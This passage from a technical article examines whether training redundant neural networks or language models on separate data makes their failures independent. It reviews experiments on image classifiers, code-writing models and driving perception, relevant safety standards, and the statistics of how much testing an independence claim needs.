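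A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 models would fail on only 2.3 percent of the problems. The error rates and ρ determine the joint failure rate exactly only when there are two channels. With three or more, a small set of inputs can make every channel fail without raising the pairwise correlations much. The 5.2 percent figure is based on few problems, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Mistakes in the answer key or the grading would also look like failures shared by every model. Chen regraded all the answers after discovering that an earlier grading program had marked some models unfairly.

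### What counts as excess agreement

Interpreting any of these correlations requires a baseline for how much agreement to expect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically with that baseline and with the models and questions compared. For example, two good models will both tend to fail hard questions, and whether this counts as a shared flaw or simply as difficulty depends on the baseline.

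*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that forecasting errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82 across three companies' models. These high correlations are weak evidence of shared training data, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose that half of the events happen and that two forecasters pick their probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each error then has a variance of 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, and the covariance is 0.25, so the errors correlate at 0.86 even though the forecasts are unrelated.

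The joint failure rate of two detectors matters to an engineer whatever its cause. To find out whether training on a second data source would lower that rate, the engineer needs a baseline pair with the same accuracy, tested on the same images but trained on data from one source.

### Programs written by different models

Studies of generated code are closer to the original N-version experiments because they count failures on shared tests. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. They excluded programs that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on ordinary inputs and on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows.

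On ordinary inputs, the number of test failures shared by a pair of programs exceeded the number expected by chance by an average of 2.04 standard deviations. With ten tests per problem, dividing by √(10 − 1) = 3 converts this into a failure correlation of roughly 0.7. Pairs from different models scored 0.36 lower than pairs from the same model, or about 0.12 lower in correlation. The failures were more correlated on edge cases, where a backup would be most useful.

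The benefit was larger when three programs voted. Nogueira and colleagues found that majority voting among three programs from one model achieved 27 percent of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, while voting among programs from a mixture of models achieved 44 percent. Mixing programming languages raised this share only from 37 to 44 percent, and mixing prompts from 41 to 44 percent.

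The results depended a good deal on which models were paired. The pair with the least correlated failures achieved 59 percent of the possible improvement with three programs and 69 percent with five. But the most reliable pair was 97 percent reliable, while the better of its two models was 98 percent reliable alone. A second source can lower the correlation and still fail to improve on the best single channel if weaker channels can outvote it in a majority vote.

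The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them judged a grid by totals such as its dimensions and ignored how its cells were arranged. Programs whose failures are weakly correlated on one set of tests can therefore still share a weakness that other inputs would expose.

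Ron and colleagues found a similarly specific mistake when they repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment. One part of the task requires finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by agents from several companies.

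Among the pairs in which both programs had failures, 34 of the 52 from the same agent (65 percent) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 from different agents (55 percent). Programs from different agents were also more likely to complement each other, with 32 percent of pairs having a correlation of zero or less, compared with 12 percent of pairs from the same agent. All the agents worked from the same specification, so the experiment cannot show how much of the overlap came from their training data.

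### The comparisons side by side

The table shows how each kind of separation changed the measured outcome. Tasks and baselines differ between rows, so the sizes of the changes cannot be compared directly. The first row repeats the partition result given earlier.

| Separation | Design | Measure | Change | Main confounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of one dataset | Gottschalk and colleagues: pairs of small image classifiers | ρ | 0.71 → 0.58 on letters; 0.73 → 0.66 on photographs | Unexplained loss of accuracy |
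| Image collections | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues: ResNet-50 paired with ALIGN instead of a reseeded copy | ρ and joint failure rate | 0.76 → 0.37; 19.4% → 12.5% | Objective, architecture and amount of data |
| Regions and fleets | Wang and colleagues: car detectors exchanged between five datasets | Accuracy only | No measure of joint failure | Lidar and weather; mostly errors in box size |
| Hospitals | Cohen, Hashir and colleagues: X-ray networks tested across datasets | Accuracy and agreement | Some accurate networks disagreed; some that agreed were poor | Different use of the same labels |
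| Sensor views | Gottschalk and colleagues: five views of a digit, against one picture of a letter | Mean ρ | 0.67 → 0.24 | Different tasks; much less accurate networks |
| Language-model families | Gorbett and colleagues: pairs across families instead of within them | ρ and joint failure rate | 0.36 → 0.26; 9.8% → 8.9% | Varying accuracy; overlapping web data |
| Models that write code | Nogueira and colleagues: votes among three programs from mixed models instead of one | Share of the improvement expected under independence | 27% → 44% | Unequal quality of models; same problem statements |

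## What safety guidance says and how much testing an independence claim needs

An engineer who trains two networks on separate data has to convince an assessor that the networks seldom fail together. Published guidance supports using different training data but gives no simple rule for how much independence this provides. Proving independence by testing takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

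### What the standards cover

Under ISO 26262, a road-vehicle safety standard, engineers who rely on two parts being independent are expected to analyse how those parts could fail together. The standard's vocabulary distinguishes common-cause from cascading failures. Its companion for AI is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). According to slides by Jama Software (2025), which sells requirements-management tools, developers should apply the AI document together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a network missing a pedestrian because of gaps in its training data.

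ISO/PAS 8800 has separate clauses on architecture, data and safety analysis, and an argument for splitting a dataset involves all three. The clauses are behind a paywall, and the free tables of contents do not show whether separate training data counts as a measure against common-cause failures.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the final draft of a technical report known as TR 5469, covers other industries too. Its subsection "Redundancy, ensemble concepts and diversity" is also behind a paywall and takes up about one page of more than seventy. Nemko, a testing and certification company, points out that the report offers guidance and that nobody can certify a product against it. The report's successor, TS 22440, will have a part containing requirements. The comment period for a draft of another part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

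The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts a common target for safety-critical systems, one error in a billion, with the best image classifier's accuracy of 97 percent. If failures were independent, six such classifiers would be enough, because the probability of all six failing together would be 0.03⁶, which is less than one in a billion. But common-cause failures would keep the error rate above some minimum, however many classifiers were added.

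To close this gap, the National Academies suggest adding radar and lidar, which can work when camera-based recognition fails, or using networks that give reliable estimates of their uncertainty. Their chapters on engineering and future research do not discuss training redundant networks on separate data. They do recommend separate data for testing, and say that the team verifying a network should write its own data requirements and collect its own data.

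The National Academies also note that a network has no written specification of its task, so its training examples serve as the specification. Two networks trained on parts of one dataset are therefore like two programs written from the same specification, as in the Knight and Leveson experiment. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a member of the study committee, warns that companies often collect training data as a side effect of ordinary business, with little regard for where the system will operate. Splitting such data would leave the same gaps in both parts.

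### Advice from researchers and a claim from industry

Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov give more specific advice in *Mitigating potential deviations*, from TIGARS, a research project on the safety of self-driving vehicles. They list different training datasets, designs and development tools among several practical ways to make networks differ. But they write that "Independence of failures should not be assumed", and they advise estimating the correlation between failures from experimental data where possible. As an example of diversity, they recommend sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels.

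Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest assigning different driving conditions to different networks, and tried this on a small radio-controlled car. One network classified the track as straight or corner, and a specialist network for that type of track then steered. This did much better than a single network in initial offline tests, although the first network sometimes selected the wrong specialist. Only one specialist steers at a time, so neither can compensate for the other's failure. Splitting training data by driving condition could similarly produce two specialists instead of two channels that can each handle all conditions.

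Developers have sometimes made stronger claims. A 2019 article in NVIDIA's *DRIVE Labs* series describes three networks that find a car's path along a motorway. It calls their outputs "largely independent" because the networks differ in training data, encoding, architecture and outputs, but it doesn't report a failure correlation or a count of joint failures.

These networks differ more than two networks trained on halves of one dataset would. One predicts lane lines, another predicts the edges of the drivable path, and a third predicts the centre of the path. The third learned from routes that people drove, so it should not inherit mistakes made by people labelling lane lines. Glare in a shared camera could still affect all three.

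NVIDIA used agreement between the networks to measure confidence during the drive. If the networks make the same mistake, as the pairs tested on sketches often did, their agreement results in high confidence in the wrong path. NVIDIA's goal was to complete a 50-mile motorway loop without a human taking over. Doing so once would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that a human has to take over less often than about once every 17 miles.

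### How much test data independence would save

Independence would make a system far easier to test. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much it would reduce testing, using German traffic figures for 2019, when there was about one death per 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable scenario, automated cars have to be ten times safer than human drivers, and perception errors may account for half of the remaining risk. The tolerable rate of fatal perception errors, p_tol, is then one per 5 billion kilometres, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre.

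Let N be the number of test kilometres and α the accepted risk of approving a car that is not safe enough. A car with an error rate of exactly p_tol would complete the test without a fatal error with probability (1 − p_tol)^N. For this probability to be at most α, the test needs

N ≥ −ln(α) / p_tol.

With α = 5 percent, −ln(α) is about 3, so the car has to drive 15 billion kilometres without a fatal error. Labelling one frame every 10 metres would mean labelling 1.5 trillion frames.

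Now suppose the car has two independent channels, either of which can prevent an accident alone. If each channel fails at a rate of p per kilometre, both fail in the same kilometre with probability p². Each channel's failure rate can therefore be as high as √p_tol, or one failure in about 71,000 kilometres. Demonstrating this for both channels takes about 52 million frames, 29,000 times fewer than before. At the lowest labelling cost that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, the total cost falls from 1.16 trillion euros to about 40 million.

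The saving shrinks quickly if the failures are correlated, because the joint failure rate becomes about ρp + p². The last row of the table uses the correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues measured on EMNIST after splitting the training data.

| Assumption about the two channels | Highest allowed failure rate of each channel | Frames to label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the developer tests the whole system) | Not applicable | 1.5 trillion |
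| Independent failures | 1 in 71,000 km | 52 million |
| ρ = 0.01 | 1 in 50 million km | 37 billion |
| ρ = 0.58 | 1 in 2.9 billion km | 2.1 trillion |

The counts for two channels include a separate test set for each and a stricter confidence level, so that both results hold together with 95 percent confidence. These adjustments multiply the number of frames by about 2.5. As a result, testing the channels separately takes more data than testing the whole system once the correlation exceeds about 0.4. Even without the adjustments, a correlation of 0.01 would limit the saving from separate testing to a hundredfold. Testing both channels on the same frames would halve the counts, but the developer could then count joint failures directly.

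The figure of 52 million also depends on the unit. If failures were independent from frame to frame and the developer calculated rates per frame instead of per kilometre, about 5 million frames would be enough. The per-kilometre calculation is more cautious because it counts a joint failure whenever both channels fail within the same kilometre, even at different places.

### Why a low correlation is hard to prove

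To use the smaller test set, the developer first has to show that the channels are close enough to independent. In this example, ρ has to be no larger than about √p_tol, or 0.000014. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N samples has a standard error of about 1/√N. Let z be the number of standard errors needed for the chosen confidence level, which is 1.645 for a one-sided limit at 95 percent. The developer needs z/√N to be at most √p_tol, so

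N ≈ z² / p_tol.

Since z² is about 2.7, N is about 13.5 billion kilometres, close to the 15 billion needed to test the whole system directly. Over that distance, each channel would fail about 190,000 times, but two independent channels would fail together only about 2.7 times. The evidence for a low correlation depends on how few of these joint failures occur, and each one is a failure of the whole system.

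A weaker claim still takes as much driving as testing the joint failure rate directly. To show that channel 2 shares at most 1 percent of channel 1's failures, the developer needs about 300 failures of channel 1 with none shared, because if 1 percent were shared, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. In the table, each channel may fail once in 50 million kilometres at this correlation, so collecting 300 failures again takes 15 billion kilometres. In general, showing that the shared fraction is at most c takes about 3/c failures. At a failure rate of p per kilometre, that is 3/(cp) kilometres, the same distance as a direct test of the joint failure rate, cp.

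In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) see "no feasible way to validate failure independence", even for perception systems with different architectures and training sets. They also see no strong reason to expect independence, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. Citing a Cruise robotaxi accident, they ask whether any test set would have included pedestrians thrown under the wheels. New situations this unusual do not seem to become much rarer as developers collect more of them.

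However, Bloomfield and Rushby add that developers can establish modest confidence in independence and can detect signs that it is absent.

### What a developer can measure

Suppose a developer trains two pedestrian detectors on separate parts of a dataset and tests both on 100,000 pedestrians from new journeys. Each detector misses 100, including 30 that both miss (all figures in this example are invented).

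The developer can immediately rule out independence, because independent detectors would share an average of 0.1 misses per test and would share two or more in only about one test in 200.

The developer can also report an interval for ρ. The detectors share 30 percent of their misses, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 21 to 40 percent. Because misses are rare, ρ is almost equal to this shared fraction. In traffic like the test traffic, the second detector therefore reduces misses by a factor of 2.5 to 4.7. Even if the detectors had shared no misses, the developer could claim with 95 percent confidence only that ρ is below about 0.03.

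This interval treats each miss as a separate event, so it would be too narrow if, say, one badly lit crossing accounted for ten of the shared misses. A better method is to resample whole journeys at random many times and recalculate ρ each time.

Testing on hard inputs reveals more joint failures for the same labelling effort. Suppose the developer also collects images of 2,000 pedestrians who are partly hidden or walking through rain at night. Each detector misses 200 of them, including 120 that both miss. This test reveals four times as many joint failures as the ordinary test with one fiftieth as many pedestrians, although finding suitable images takes extra work.

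To convert this result into a rate for the road, the developer needs to know how common such pedestrians are. If they make up 0.5 percent of all pedestrians, they account for 0.005 × 0.06 = 0.0003, or 300 joint misses per million, which matches the rate in the ordinary test. If they make up 1 percent, the figure doubles to 600. The test also doesn't cover difficult conditions that the developer did not think of.

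To allow for this uncertainty, the developer can assume a cautious value for the beta factor (β), the share of failures common to all channels. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, also uses this factor. For hardware, engineers usually assume a β of about 1 to 10 percent, but most of the correlations between networks in the earlier experiments were several times higher.

In this example, the developer could set β to 0.6, the share of misses that the detectors had in common on hard inputs. Then

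joint failure rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)² ≈ 0.6 × 0.001,

or 600 per million pedestrians. The safety argument then counts on the second detector to reduce misses only by a factor of 1.7. This is cautious if the detectors really share 30 percent of their misses, but it could still be too optimistic in snow if neither detector trained on snow.

### Testing whether the split helped

None of these measurements shows whether splitting the data reduced joint failures. Testing that requires the comparison proposed earlier, with a second pair of networks, both trained on all the data but with different random seeds.

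Suppose the second pair shares 40 misses on the same 100,000 pedestrians, compared with 30 for the pair trained on separate parts. Twenty pedestrians count toward both totals, leaving 20 joint misses unique to the second pair and 10 unique to the first. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one test in ten. With four times as many pedestrians and the same proportions, it would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

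A developer could therefore use a few hundred thousand pedestrians to test whether a split helps, but proving independence takes billions of kilometres of driving. Results also vary between training runs, so the developer should train several pairs of each kind. An assessor can ask the developer to search for near-duplicates and to test whether a classifier can tell the two training sets apart, but neither check replaces counting joint failures.

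### Combining the channels and adding a backup

The developer also has to test how the system combines its channels. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking with a bicycle. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. But the system kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other object, so it never predicted her path correctly. A count of joint detection failures would not have included this accident, because radar and lidar had both detected her.

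A modest claim about redundancy can still be useful if another safeguard protects against joint failures. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of nuclear power plants, which have a control system, a second system that intervenes if the plant moves outside safe limits, and an emergency shutdown system. The first two reduce how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown, but only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target.

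In a car, two different perception systems could similarly reduce how often a simpler emergency brake has to act. With β = 0.6, the brake would have to handle 600 missed pedestrians per million instead of 1,000. Engineers would need to build and verify the brake by conventional methods, without relying on a neural network to recognise what is ahead, so it might stop the car for a harmless object such as a cardboard box.
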